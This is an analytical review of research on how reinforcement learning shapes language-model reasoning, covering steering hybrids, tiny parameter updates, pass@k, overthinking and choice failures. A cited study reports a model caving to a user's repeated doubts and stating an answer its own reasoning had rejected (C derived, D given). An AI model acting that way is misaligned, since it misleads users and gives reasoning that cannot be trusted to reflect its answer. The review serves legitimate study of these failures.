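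The researchers then measured how much of the accuracy gap between the two models this hybrid closed. These are the results on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems:

| Reasoning model | Base accuracy | Hybrid accuracy | Reasoning model's accuracy | Gap recovered | Tokens steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Reinforcement learning* | | | | | |
| ORZ-0.5B | 27.3 | 36.2 | 36.6 | 95% | 5.9% |
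| ORZ-1.5B | 39.1 | 55.2 | 58.6 | 83% | 4.9% |
| ORZ-7B | 63.9 | 75.7 | 87.6 | 50% | 5.9% |
| ORZ-32B | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 60% | 12.2% |
| *Distillation* | | | | | |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 66.5 | 68.1 | 93.4 | 6% | 12.0% |
| R1-Distill-8B | 32.3 | 33.1 | 94.0 | 1% | 12.5% |
| R1-Distill-14B | 63.4 | 69.5 | 97.0 | 18% | 12.9% |
| R1-Distill-32B | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 15% | 23.4% |
| *Mixed* | | | | | |
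| QwQ-32B | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 | 14% | 22.7% |

Across three mathematics tests, the hybrids recovered about 76% of the gain from reinforcement learning while steering roughly 5% to 12% of tokens. The paper reports 11% for distilled models, which matches the average with QwQ-32B included, but the four distilled models alone average about 8%.

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use kinds of reasoning it already has, while distillation teaches new ones. Control experiments on two of the pairs support the idea that timing and selection matter. The full method recovered about 77% of the gap on two of the tests, but only 20% to 28% with categories picked at random. Steering at random positions recovered 28% with the larger model and made the smaller one perform worse than its base model.

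The evidence is weaker for the larger models. On the two harder tests, the 7B and 32B hybrids recovered only 49% to 60% of the gain from reinforcement learning, leaving about half unexplained. The researchers acknowledge that the poor results for distilled models could come from badly fitted vectors rather than new kinds of reasoning.

A larger question is how much of the skill lies in the timing of the steering. The hybrid consults the reasoning model at every token to decide whether to steer and which vector to use, so even a decision not to steer conveys information from the reasoning model. If a hybrid steers 6% of tokens with one of 15 vectors, its pattern of interventions can carry up to about 0.56 bits per token, or 280 bits over a 500-token solution. Specifying a whole number from 0 to 999 takes only 10 bits. Sparsity alone therefore doesn't rule out the steering supplying correct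 answers, although Venhoff and colleagues argue that such sparse steering cannot do so by itself.

The vectors are probably too crude to contain hidden answers. Still, a model that can solve the problem guides the base model throughout. A weak chess player might win many games if a grandmaster whispered "attack" or "defend" at the right moments, but most of the skill would be the grandmaster's. The experiment is good evidence that base models can carry out many of the reasoning steps, but it does not show that knowing when to take them is a small addition to what they can already do.

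Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, analysed a mathematical model in which timing is all there is to learn. The learner already has every skill it needs, and training changes only the probability of using each skill at each step. With 10 skills and 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences. Whether an outcome reward can lead to the right one depends on this ratio:

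ρ = P(correct answer | skill used at this step) / P(correct answer | skill not used at this step)

Training encourages a skill at a given step if ρ is above 1 and discourages it if ρ is below 1. When the right skill has a clear advantage at every step, the number of training rounds needed grows only with the square of the length of the reasoning. Without that advantage, learning can take exponentially long or settle on a wrong sequence of skills.

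The right step can lose its advantage if the base model is weak. Suppose the right step leads to a correct answer only 2% of the time, because the model usually makes a mistake afterward, while a crude shortcut works 10% of the time. The ratio of the two success rates is then 0.2, so training discourages the right step. A model can therefore have all the necessary skills and still fail to learn when to use them.

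### How small can the change be?

Another way to judge how much a model learns is to limit how much of it training can change. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, did this with a method called TinyLoRA. It freezes the model's weights and adds a correction to each weight matrix W, built from the matrix's own strongest directions:

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ

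Here U, Σ and V come from W, and each P is a fixed random matrix. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁, v₂ and so on. Many weight matrices can share these numbers, so the smallest possible update is a single number.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on hard mathematics problems with GRPO. Training 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes, produced about two-thirds of the average gain from training all 7.6 billion:

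| Test | No training | 13 parameters | 196 parameters | All parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 88.2 | 91.8 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| MATH-500 | 64.6 | 74.6 | 76.6 | 78.2 |
| Minerva Math | 25.7 | 27.1 | 37.1 | 38.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 30.1 | 36.3 | 38.8 | 40.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 3.3 | 16.0 | 16.7 | 20.0 |
| AMC 2023 | 30.0 | 54.5 | 57.5 | 62.5 |
| Average | 40.3 | 50.1 | 53.2 | 55.2 |

The gain varies a lot between tests. On Minerva Math, a set of undergraduate science and mathematics problems, training 13 parameters raised the score by 1.4 points, compared with 12.9 points for full training. The scores for no training and full training come from an earlier study, so differences in the test set-up may explain part of the gaps.

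The paper's best-known result, 91% on GSM8K with 13 trained parameters, needs more caution because the paper gives two different baselines for it. The text puts the untrained model's score at 76%, which makes the gain 15 points. The results table lists 88.2% for that model and 76.0% for its 3-billion-parameter relative. If 88.2% is the right baseline, the gain is about 3 points.

Even so, this study gives stronger support than the hybrid models to the idea that a model has to learn only a little to choose well. The hybrid gets new guidance on every problem, while the 13 numbers are the same for all problems. They hold only 208 bits, too few for detailed rules about when to check a step or change course. If the trained model does these things at better moments, most of what it uses to decide must already have been in the network.

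Morris and colleagues suggest that the starting model already had the knowledge and training only had to change its style, perhaps towards writing longer solutions. Learning a style would be much simpler than learning good judgement. The starting model's developers had also already trained it to follow instructions, so it was not a plain base model.

All the tests were in mathematics, and the results varied between models. Llama models needed updates about ten times as large as Qwen models did to reach the same performance, and barely improved with fewer than five parameters. Morris and colleagues note that Qwen's original training may have included similar problems, in which case a tiny change could be enough to bring back familiar solutions. Larger models needed fewer trained parameters.

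The training method also mattered. Fine-tuning on written solutions with 13 parameters reached only 83% on GSM8K. The researchers attribute this to the fact that a written solution contains many details irrelevant to correctness, all of which the model has to absorb, while a reward gives at most one bit of information per attempt, and that bit is always relevant.

*On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2025) found a similar difference after ordinary, full-size training. The researchers took the total change to each weight matrix, kept only its strongest component and rescaled it. With reinforcement learning, the reduced models reached about 99% of the fully trained models' accuracy on average. Distilled and fine-tuned models needed many more components. One component per matrix still amounts to millions of numbers, so this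 limit is much looser than 13 parameters.

A small change can also take many attempts to find. The GSM8K experiment used about 90,000, with three passes over 7,500 problems and four attempts at each problem per pass.

Bangera and Gupta looked for changes inside OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, across 13 saved stages of reinforcement learning. Its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 58.0% to 61.3% over those stages. They planted arithmetic errors in the model's solutions and trained small classifiers, called probes, to detect the errors from its internal activations. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probes scored between 0.80 and 0.84 for one type of error at every stage, with no clear trend.

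Another probe classified activations as coming from early or late in training. It scored 0.93 on activations at the final answer but did little better than chance on those at the reasoning steps. In this model, training seems to have changed how the network produced its answer more than how it represented mistakes. But the improvement was small, the first checkpoint was saved after 200 training steps, and a probe can show that information is present without showing that the model uses it.

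### Counting problems solved in many attempts

If a base model already has the reasoning, it should solve the same problems as the trained model given enough attempts. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If the model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its expected pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

With one attempt (k = 1), a model has to both find the right answer and deliver it. With many attempts, checking against the answer key in effect replaces the model's own choice among answers, since one correct attempt is enough however many are wrong. The measure then comes closer to testing only whether the model can find the answer, although an attempt that finds the right answer but delivers another still counts as wrong.

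*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models' performance on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning before and after reinforcement learning. It measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models scored higher at k = 1, but the base models matched and then exceeded them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva Math, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at k = 128. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

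For example, suppose a base model solves problem A on 10% of attempts and problem B on 2%. Training raises the success rate on A to 90% and lowers the rate on B to 0.05%. Average pass@1 rises from 6% to 45%, but average pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 56%, because the trained model rarely solves B even in 256 attempts.

Yue and colleagues also found that the trained model solved almost no problems from the 2024 AIME competition that its base model had not solved. For two of the competition's problems, they measured the probability that the base model assigned to the trained model's solutions, and found that these solutions were among the kinds of text the base model was most likely to write. By contrast, distillation raised the whole pass@k curve, which fits the hybrid study's finding that distilled models acquire something new.

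If these results are right, reinforcement learning mostly helps a model choose among answers it could already produce, but the model still has a lot to learn about choosing. Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms by subtracting the trained model's pass@1 from the base model's pass@256. The gap stayed above 40 points for all six. It would close only if the trained model could solve on its first attempt every problem that the base model can solve in 256 attempts.

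Part of that gap is luck, however. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed at random would find the right one within 256 attempts 23% of the time, and within 1,024 attempts 64% of the time. A model that varies its guesses therefore has an advantage at large k over one that keeps returning to the same wrong answer, even if it reasons no better.

Yue and colleagues checked whether the base model's rare successes were lucky guesses by reading the reasoning behind them. For 24 of the 25 hardest GSM8K problems that the base model solved, at least one correct answer followed from sound reasoning. The same was true for 5 of the 6 clear cases on AIME problems. Programming tests also showed the crossover between base and trained models, and passing every test by guessing is almost impossible there. Luck therefore probably doesn't explain the whole pattern, although the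 hand-checked samples were small.

A low pass@k is also hard to interpret because whether a solution is "in" the base model depends on how many attempts one is willing to count. A model that fails 256 times in a row could still have a true success rate of about 1%, and with an astronomical number of attempts, even random typing would produce a correct proof. A model that goes from one success in 10,000 attempts to one in two has gained a useful ability, even if its pass@k barely changes at a large enough k.

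### Can training reach problems the base model did not solve?

The tilting formula suggests that the loss at large k is avoidable. Multiplying the odds of a correct response never lowers the chance of solving a problem, so an ideal tilt would raise pass@k at every k. But actual training samples only a few attempts per problem. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes the loss to problems that the base model rarely solves. Training can settle on a wrong approach to such a problem before the model produces a correct attempt.

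The loss also does not always occur. In Bangera and Gupta's small model, pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, although this is a difference of only three problems in their sample of 128.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, blame the loss of diversity on continued training on problems the model can already solve. If one of 8 attempts at a problem succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1/8, which implies a pass@256 of almost exactly 100%. Further training on that problem can hardly raise pass@256, but it still narrows the range of solutions the model tries. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 20 passes over the same problems, it learned most of what this training could teach it about choosing in the first five. The last 15 raised average pass@1 on two hard tests only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256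 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

Chen and colleagues also found that some problems the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during ordinary reinforcement learning. The average did not show these gains because losses on other problems were larger. A single new success is weak evidence of a change, because if nothing had changed, it would be equally likely to come before or after training. Under the same assumption, the chance that all five successes on a problem would come after training is about 3%.

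In a further experiment, they trained only on problems where all 8 current attempts had failed. GRPO gives no training signal for such groups, so they used a different rule that makes failed attempts less likely and shifts probability to other responses. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. A refined version matched or beat the base model's pass@256 on all four tests, but its pass@1 was lower than GRPO's on three of them. Better search and more reliable choice can therefore conflict, at least with these methods.

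In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) combined reinforcement learning with solutions from a teacher. In each of three rounds, they gave the model up to 256 attempts at every training problem and sorted the problems by how soon a correct answer appeared. They then fine-tuned the model on the teacher's solutions to 20 problems near or just beyond its limit and continued with GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. Across five models, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. After training, the models solved 226 of the 538 test problems they had previously failed to solve in 256 attempts.

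This shows that training can take a model past its starting limit, but not that reinforcement learning alone did so, since each round included solutions from a teacher. A few examples may have introduced methods that the model then learned to use reliably. The counts of unsolved problems are also uncertain. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the paper's success rates imply about 53 before training, but the paper reports 86.

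Some of the gain may have nothing to do with search. One starting model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, was already a distilled reasoning model, yet it solved only 15.2% of MATH-500 problems on its first attempt. The distilled models in Venhoff and colleagues' study all scored above 93% on the same test. A gap that large suggests that the test set-up cut traces short or failed to recognise answers, so the model may already have been able to solve some of the newly solved problems but had not produced an answer that counted.

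## How often does a model find the right answer and then give a wrong one?

To tell whether a model never found the right answer or found it and then gave another, researchers have to look for the right answer in the reasoning that preceded the wrong one. Some interrupt the model at each step and make it answer immediately. Others read the trace and check whether it derives the right answer. Interruption is easy to automate and finds many cases, but some of them are lucky guesses.

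### Interrupting the model at every step

Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, used a prefix method, where a prefix is the part of a trace up to some point:

1. The model answers a question in the normal way, with a full trace and a final answer.
2. A program splits the trace into steps at its line breaks.
3. The program takes every prefix, including the empty one, and adds a cue that reads as if the model had suddenly worked out the answer. The model then has to fill in a final answer.
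4. A separate small model extracts each answer, and the program compares it with the correct one.

The first correct prefix is the shortest prefix of the reasoning that produces the correct answer. Reasoning past that point is verbose overthinking if the model still gives the correct answer, and harmful overthinking if it gives a wrong one. Verbose overthinking only wastes computation. The rate H is the share of all questions on which harmful overthinking occurs.

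If someone who knew the answers stopped every trace at its first correct prefix, the score would be the model's normal accuracy plus H, the rate of harmful overthinking. The gain from perfect stopping is therefore not separate evidence. The table shows results for MM-Eureka, one of five models that reason about images, and for two text-only models. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each.

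| Model | Test | Normal accuracy | Accuracy with perfect stopping | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-Eureka | AI2D (science diagrams) | 82.8 | 87.8 | 5.0 |
| MM-Eureka | VMCBench (questions about images) | 76.4 | 86.0 | 9.6 |
| MM-Eureka | MathVista (mathematics with images) | 72.8 | 82.4 | 9.6 |
| MM-Eureka | MMStar (questions about images) | 64.0 | 71.6 | 7.6 |
| MM-Eureka | MathVerse (mathematics with images) | 48.2 | 59.5 | 11.3 |
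| Qwen3 | GPQA | 55.8 | 77.9 | 22.1 |
| InternS1 | GPQA | 64.4 | 84.7 | 20.3 |
| Qwen3 | AIME 2025 | 58.3 | 91.7 | 33.3 |
| InternS1 | AIME 2025 | 38.9 | 72.2 | 33.3 |

Across the image models, H ranged from 3.9% for DualMind-VLM on AI2D to 23.3% for R1-VL on MathVision, another set of mathematics problems with images. The paper's summary reports a largest gain of 21%. The average gain was nearly 10 points, more than these models had gained from being trained to reason.

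The AIME scores of 58.3% and 38.9% may cover only part of the exam. A single run on all 30 problems cannot produce either score, but 7 correct out of 12 gives the first and 7 out of 18 gives the second.

When interrupted, models could give the correct answer early in their reasoning. On many image questions they could do so before any reasoning, and on AIME, Qwen3 first did so after an average of 30 steps, in traces of about 370. After 100 more steps, the chance that an interrupted model would still give the correct answer had fallen to about 20%. That figure covers only traces that continued for that long, which probably belong to harder questions.

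The researchers had another model identify what went wrong in 4,842 harmful cases from the image tests by comparing the last correct prefix with the full trace. Most of the new errors were misreadings of the image or faulty logic, and arithmetic was never the most common type. In one case, the tested model correctly counted six bricks, then wrote that two were missing on the right and changed its answer to five.

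Caldarella and colleagues tried stopping each trace early, once the forced answer had stayed the same for five steps in a row. This cut the average trace from 17.2 steps to 8.9, but accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.3%. Stopping after two unchanged answers cut the average to 5.1 steps, with an accuracy of 63.2%. The researchers conclude that early stopping removes wasted reasoning but doesn't reduce harmful reasoning.

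The accuracy figures support this, but H could not have risen from 10.1% to 18.4% with the five-step rule, as reported, if both settings used the same traces and counted them in the same way. Cutting a trace short cannot create new correct prefixes, so accuracy and H together cannot exceed the original 76.6%, but with the five-step rule they total 82.7%.

In a comparison between two models, shorter reasoning also went with a lower H. DualMind-VLM, which was trained to decide when to reason at length, wrote traces half as long as VL-Rethinker's. Its accuracy was about the same, and its H was 8.6%, compared with 11.1% for VL-Rethinker.

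### How much of this is luck?

Perfect stopping uses the answer key, so it counts every lucky guess as a success. Suppose a model knows nothing about a four-option question and makes ten independent guesses during the trace. At least one guess is right 94% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁰). The last guess is wrong 75% of the time, and in 92% of those cases an earlier one was right. The method would count 69% of such questions as harmful overthinking, even though the model never worked out the answer.

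Real traces contain fewer independent guesses than steps, because neighbouring prefixes are nearly identical. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) reports about three brief changes of answer per trace on multiple-choice and numerical questions, each of which soon reverts. If a model guesses among four options and its final guess is wrong, there is a 58% chance that at least one of three earlier independent guesses was right. On GPQA, 50% of Qwen3's errors (22.1 out of 44.2) and 57% of InternS1's (20.3 out of 35.6) followed an earlier correct answer. Guessing could therefore account for the whole effect on this test, though the models were probably not guessing on every question they got wrong.

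Evidence from image questions suggests that a model can start with the correct answer while barely preferring it. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) measured the probability that Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave each option, before and during its reasoning, on questions it ultimately answered wrongly. Before any reasoning, the average was 0.285 for the correct option and 0.268 for the wrong one it later chose. A quarter of the way through the trace, the wrong option was ahead, and it stayed ahead. When the initial lead is this small, the prefix method will often record a correct answer at the start and count the later switch as harmful overthinking, even though the model had hardly any preference.

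Interrupting a model can also distort its answer. In *Reasoning Instructions Can Break Answer Decoding in Vision–Language Models* (2026), one model's share of "A" answers on AI2D rose from 24% to 95% when the prompt included an instruction to reason but the answer was read off immediately. A model with this bias gets credit whenever A happens to be correct. Prompt endings that asked directly for an answer worked much better. The cue in *Thinking Past the Answer* is of that type, so the bias there is probably smaller.

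Caldarella and colleagues answer the worry about luck by comparing question formats. If lucky guesses explained the effect, it should be larger on multiple-choice questions, where guessing is easy. But among questions that a model answered correctly at some point, the harmful share was 24% for free-form questions and 11% for multiple-choice questions.

This is a good reply, and another experiment supports part of it. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) interrupted a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 200 grade-school word problems. Of the problems it eventually got right, it could answer fewer than 4% after the first step, since a lucky guess is unlikely when the answer can be any number. Accuracy then rose gradually.

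Still, the free-form questions were different from the multiple-choice ones and may have been harder, with longer traces and more chances to go wrong. Qwen3 also got 25% of the AIME problems right from an empty trace, far too many to explain by guessing among a thousand whole numbers. The model may have seen some of the problems in training, or it may have done some calculation after the cue. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) guards against the second possibility by limiting the reply to 16 tokens and excluding cases where the model resumes its calculation. It also measures separately whether an answer is correct at one point and whether it stays correct at every later point.

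Forcing an answer can miss correct results too. Wang and Zhu (2026), in *The Detection-Extraction Gap*, cut Qwen3-32B's traces on MATH-500 after the first 10%. For 70% of the problems, at least three-quarters of free continuations from that point ended correctly, but a forced answer was correct for only 34%. Forced answers were often intermediate results. For instance, when the task was to apply a function several times, the model gave the value after the first few applications. But a free continuation lets the model do the remaining work, so its success doesn't show that the model already had the answer. The gap shrank to less than 5 points by 70% of the way through the trace, so later forced answers are more trustworthy.

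Wang and Zhu also report that continuations succeeded 81% of the time from the halfway point of a trace but only 68% from the 90% point. The drop more likely comes from a difference in the set-up, such as a limit on length, than from damage done by further reasoning. Averaged over many traces, continuing from any point is equivalent to running the model from the start, so with the same settings the success rate should be the same wherever the trace is cut.

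The same argument shows that some loss is unavoidable. If 90% of the continuations from some point in a trace end correctly, one in ten will still end wrongly. The prefix method may count that one as harmful overthinking, even if stopping at that point would have been no better on average. A fairer test compares the answers a model would give at different points across many questions, without using the answer key to choose the point. In such a comparison, Qwen3 and InternS1 scored 19 to 33 points higher with their full traces than with empty ones.

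### Counting answers that flip

A related approach varies how many tokens a model can use to think and counts how often its answer changes from right to wrong. Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) did this in *When More Thinking Hurts* with two 32-billion-parameter models on 60 AIME problems. They set limits from 500 to 16,000 tokens, cut off traces that ran too long, and added "Wait" when a model tried to finish early. They report that accuracy for the model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 peaked at 55.8% with 12,000 tokens and fell to 54.9% with 16,000. Beyond about 7,000 tokens, answers changed from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right.

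The study's numbers cannot all be correct. The researchers describe deterministic runs on 60 problems, but 55.8% of 60 is 33.5 problems. Their table also lists 79 right-to-wrong flips and 24 wrong-to-right flips between 12,000 and 16,000 tokens, a net loss of 55 correct answers, yet accuracy fell by the equivalent of half a problem. The table also lists flips after 16,000 tokens, where the experiment ended. The study does include plausible examples. In one, a model correctly counted 220 arrangements, then changed its answer to 198 after raising the possibility that it had overcounted. But the study's counts can't be used to measure how often this happens.

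The LessWrong post *fragile correctness cases of reasoning harming performance* gives an independent count. The experiment interrupted Gemma 4 12B, a small open model from 2026, on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge with up to ten options per question, and 198 from GPQA. The model had the right answer at some point and then lost it on 12.2% of the MMLU-Pro questions and 28.8% of the GPQA questions, or 14.9% overall. A narrower count gave 4.3%.

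Guessing could explain many of these losses, as the paper acknowledges. When the model attempted the same questions again, it lost a right answer in 46.8% of cases, much more often than on other questions. This shows that some questions are prone to the problem, but they could be the ones where the model guesses. In about a quarter of the original cases, though, the model had given the answer it lost on the rerun a probability above 0.9, which is stronger evidence that it wasn't just guessing. A quarter of 14.9% is about 4% of all questions, a more reasonable estimate of how often this model abandons an answer it strongly favours.

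*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) shows how much the result of a single attempt can depend on chance. The study tested two small open models, Gemma 4 E4B and Ministral 3 3B, on 89 mathematics problems. In 148 cases where a model had succeeded in one, two or three of four attempts, it was given four more. In 55 of those cases, the model had three to five successes across all eight attempts. When a model succeeds about half the time, chance alone can explain a right answer followed by a wrong one.

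Noise may also explain some apparent overthinking in the same study. On 5 of 40 problems, Gemma's success rate fell by at least half with a larger budget, but each rate came from only four attempts. If the true rate were 50% at both budgets, a drop of that size would occur by chance 14% of the time, and each problem had three comparisons in which this could happen. Ministral's traces were clearly useful, since continuing a long trace worked better than starting afresh with the same total number of tokens in all nine cases with an exact comparison.

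Hu and colleagues' survey cites a finding that reflection during reasoning mostly confirms an answer and rarely changes the outcome. Frequent flips seem to conflict with this, but the two are compatible if most flips happen before the trace has stated an answer. Interrupting the model at that stage produces an answer it had not yet written down, so giving a different answer later isn't a change of mind in the ordinary sense.

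### Looking for the answer in the text

Reading the trace avoids this problem because the correct answer has to appear in the model's reasoning. In *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026) sorted the errors that a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 made on the 500 problems of MATH-500. They labelled some errors by hand and used GPT-5 for the rest, after adjusting its instructions until it agreed with the human labels more than 95% of the time. In 19 of 72 errors (26%), the model had reached the correct solution but did not commit to it.

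If the model had given those 19 right answers, its score would have risen from 85.6% to 89.4%. Because there were so few errors, the true share of errors in which the model had found the right answer could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 38%.

The study mainly tested quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. One 3-bit method raised the number of errors to 265, and in 139 of them (52%) the model had found the right answer and then abandoned it. The average trace grew from 5,200 to 23,400 tokens, and some traces never reached a final answer. Another 3-bit method doubled the number of abandoned answers to 39, but other errors rose in proportion, so the share of abandoned answers stayed at 27%. Compression therefore does not always increase that share.

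In the worst case, most of the abandoned answers were recoverable. When Lotfi and colleagues made words such as "wait" and "alternatively" less probable, errors from abandoning a correct answer fell from 139 to 58, and total errors fell from 265 to 194. The model had evidently found many of the correct answers and would have given them if it had stopped reconsidering.

Sorting errors this way is difficult when a trace doesn't show the work, because a reader can't tell whether the model had found the right answer. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) examined 697 wrong traces from a counting task. In some, the model reached the right number and then abandoned it, or calculated it but never gave it as the answer. But in 434 traces, the model's answer could not be derived from the visible reasoning. Some of these traces contained no arithmetic, some broke off, and some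 contradicted the answer.

A partly finished solution is another borderline case. *KMMMU* (2026), which introduces a Korean test with images, compared two versions of Qwen3-VL-32B, a reasoning version that writes a long trace before answering and one that doesn't. In one sample of 25 questions that only the version without the long trace answered correctly, it attributed 18 of the reasoning version's failures to trouble finalising the answer. The reasoning version often had a plausible approach but stopped before completing it. Many of these are search failures under the definition used here, since a promising method is not yet a correct answer. The sample also leaves out every question that both versions got wrong.

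### Correct steps and the opposite answer

Choice failures are clearest when a program can check every step. In *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers* (Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri, 2026), the Novel Operator Test defines a logical operation by a table that gives a true or false result for each pair of inputs. Some operations are familiar, such as AND, and others have invented names, such as BLIF, which is true only when the first input is true and the second is false. The model has to apply the operation several times in a row, using the previous result each time.

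Claude Sonnet 4 made 31 errors on 450 problems with seven applications. In all 31, every step was correct and the last one gave "True", but the model then answered "False". When the researchers showed Claude the same reasoning in a new conversation and asked what the last step had computed, it gave the right value every time. On problems that mixed different operations, with three, five or seven applications, 17 of 19 errors followed the same pattern.

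In a separate run of 300 problems, Claude made 34 errors with the standard prompt and none with a longer prompt that forced it to look up each step in the table. The errors were therefore avoidable, although the look-ups were not the only change. The standard prompt told models to answer with only "True" or "False", but Claude wrote several hundred tokens of reasoning anyway. The longer prompt asked for the steps, with the final answer in a separate place. Some of the errors may have come from the conflict between being told to give only the answer and writing out the reasoning.

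With seven applications, all the errors went in the same direction, and accuracy recovered with eight. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini scored 100% with seven and close to 100% throughout. But GPT-4o, which does not reason in private, also scored 100% with seven, and QwQ-32B, which does, scored only between 86% and 93.5%. The test shows that a model can derive an answer and then state the opposite, but not that private reasoning prevents this.

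All five models in that test are old by the standards of late 2026. Another experiment used somewhat more recent models and a more realistic form of pressure, a user who keeps objecting. In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) asked Qwen3-32B a question and then challenged its answer eight times with doubts, appeals to experts or suggestions of a wrong answer, but no new evidence. A separate copy of Qwen3-32B, which saw neither the question nor the correct answer, read each reasoning trace and recorded which answer the trace supported. In one example, the user asked only "Are you sure?" The model worked through the question again in its trace and concluded that the answer was C, but then told the user it was D.

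On general-knowledge questions, the model gave up 12% of its initially correct answers. In 51% of those cases, the trace still supported the correct answer the first time the model gave a wrong one. That share was 50% on MMLU-Pro and 32% on grade-school word problems, though the word-problem result comes from only about 25 cases. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, it was 53% on MMLU-Pro.

With thinking switched off, Qwen3-32B gave up 30% of its correct answers on the general-knowledge questions, and its reasoning was still right in only 13% of those cases. Multiplying these rates gives a clearer picture of what thinking changed:

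| Share of initially correct answers | Thinking on | Thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| Abandoned although the reasoning still supported them | about 6% | about 4% |
| Abandoned without such support | about 6% | about 26% |

Thinking made it much harder to persuade the model to abandon its reasoning, but it didn't make the model any less likely to give an answer it had rejected in that reasoning. These choice failures became a larger share of errors mainly because other errors became rarer.

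The count could be inflated because the copy that read the traces saw at most 6,000 characters of each, so it could have missed a later change of answer. A separate check suggests that this was not the main cause of the mismatches. In 84% of the cases that Li and colleagues had classified as right reasoning with a wrong answer, the model favoured the correct answer immediately after the full trace.

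During training, Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's 2026 models, sometimes set out to write one answer, wrote a different one, recognised the mistake and made it again. It usually recovered eventually, according to *Answer Thrashing*, an unofficial summary of the company's report on the model. The summary gives examples of this behaviour but no rate.

### What share of errors are choice failures?

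The estimates vary widely because they come from different tasks and use different standards for having found an answer.

| Model and task | Wrong answers with a right answer earlier | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B distilled model, MATH-500 | 26% | Correct solution in the trace |
| Same model with 3-bit weights (two methods) | 27% and 52% | Correct solution in the trace |
| Claude Sonnet 4, seven logical steps | 100% (31 of 31) | Every step checked |
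| Qwen3-32B, abandoning a right answer under pressure | 32% to 51% | Trace supports the right answer |
| MM-Eureka, five image tests | 21% to 41% | Forced answers |
| Qwen3 and InternS1, GPQA | 50% and 57% | Forced answers |

For ordinary mathematics, the best single estimate is that the model had found the right answer in about a quarter of its errors, based on 72 errors by one small model. The figures from forced answers are higher but include an unknown amount of luck. The 100% for Claude comes from a task so simple that the model almost always found the answer, so almost all its errors came from choosing the wrong one to give. A high share can therefore reflect skill at finding answers as much as poor choices about which to give, and it should rise as models get better at finding answers unless they also get better at giving them.

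Stronger models may fail differently on hard problems. *HyperLogic* (2026) sorted the errors of several frontier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, on difficult logic questions in Chinese. Between 50% and 64% of each model's errors came from missing valid cases or including invalid ones, and another 12% to 26% came from misreading a rule or condition. This suggests that most of the errors were failures to find the right answer. But *HyperLogic* classified the wrong answers rather than the reasoning traces, so it could not distinguish a model that listed every case in its trace and left one out of its reply from a model that never found that case.

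None of these studies measures this share for the strongest models of late 2026. Such models may also lose correct answers by thinking longer. The LessWrong post points out that, in Anthropic's own tests, Claude Opus 4.8 solved fewer software tasks at its highest thinking setting than at the one below. But the lower average doesn't show whether the model had found correct solutions to the tasks it failed, and outsiders can't check when a developer keeps the full traces private. The studies' figures also cover only questions with a known answer, because every method here searches the trace for that answer.

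## Does the final answer come from the written reasoning?

A model could settle on an answer inside the network before it writes any reasoning, and then write a trace that leads up to it. Anyone who searches a trace for the right answer assumes this doesn't happen. If it does, better written reasoning need not give better answers. Suppose training raises the share of traces that reach the right result from 70% to 80%. If every final answer follows from the trace, accuracy rises by 10 points. If the model settles half of its answers without using the trace, and no more accurately than before, accuracy rises by only 5 points.

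This also bears on choice failures. When a model derives "True" and then answers "False", as Claude Sonnet 4 did on chains of logical steps, the answer may never have depended on the derivation.

### Decisions that come before the reasoning

A model with tools must decide whether to call one or reply directly. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, looked for this decision in a model's activations just before it wrote its first reasoning token. They tested two small open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on the When2Call and BFCL request sets. Their probe estimates the probability of a tool call as σ(w · h), where h is the list of activations at one layer, w is a list of learned weights, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1.

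Given one request that led to a tool call and one that didn't, the probe ranked them correctly more than 90% of the time for both models on both tests. Its accuracy dropped early in the trace, about 5% of the way through, and was nearly perfect by the end. The probe's prediction before the trace matched its prediction at the end more than 80% of the time.

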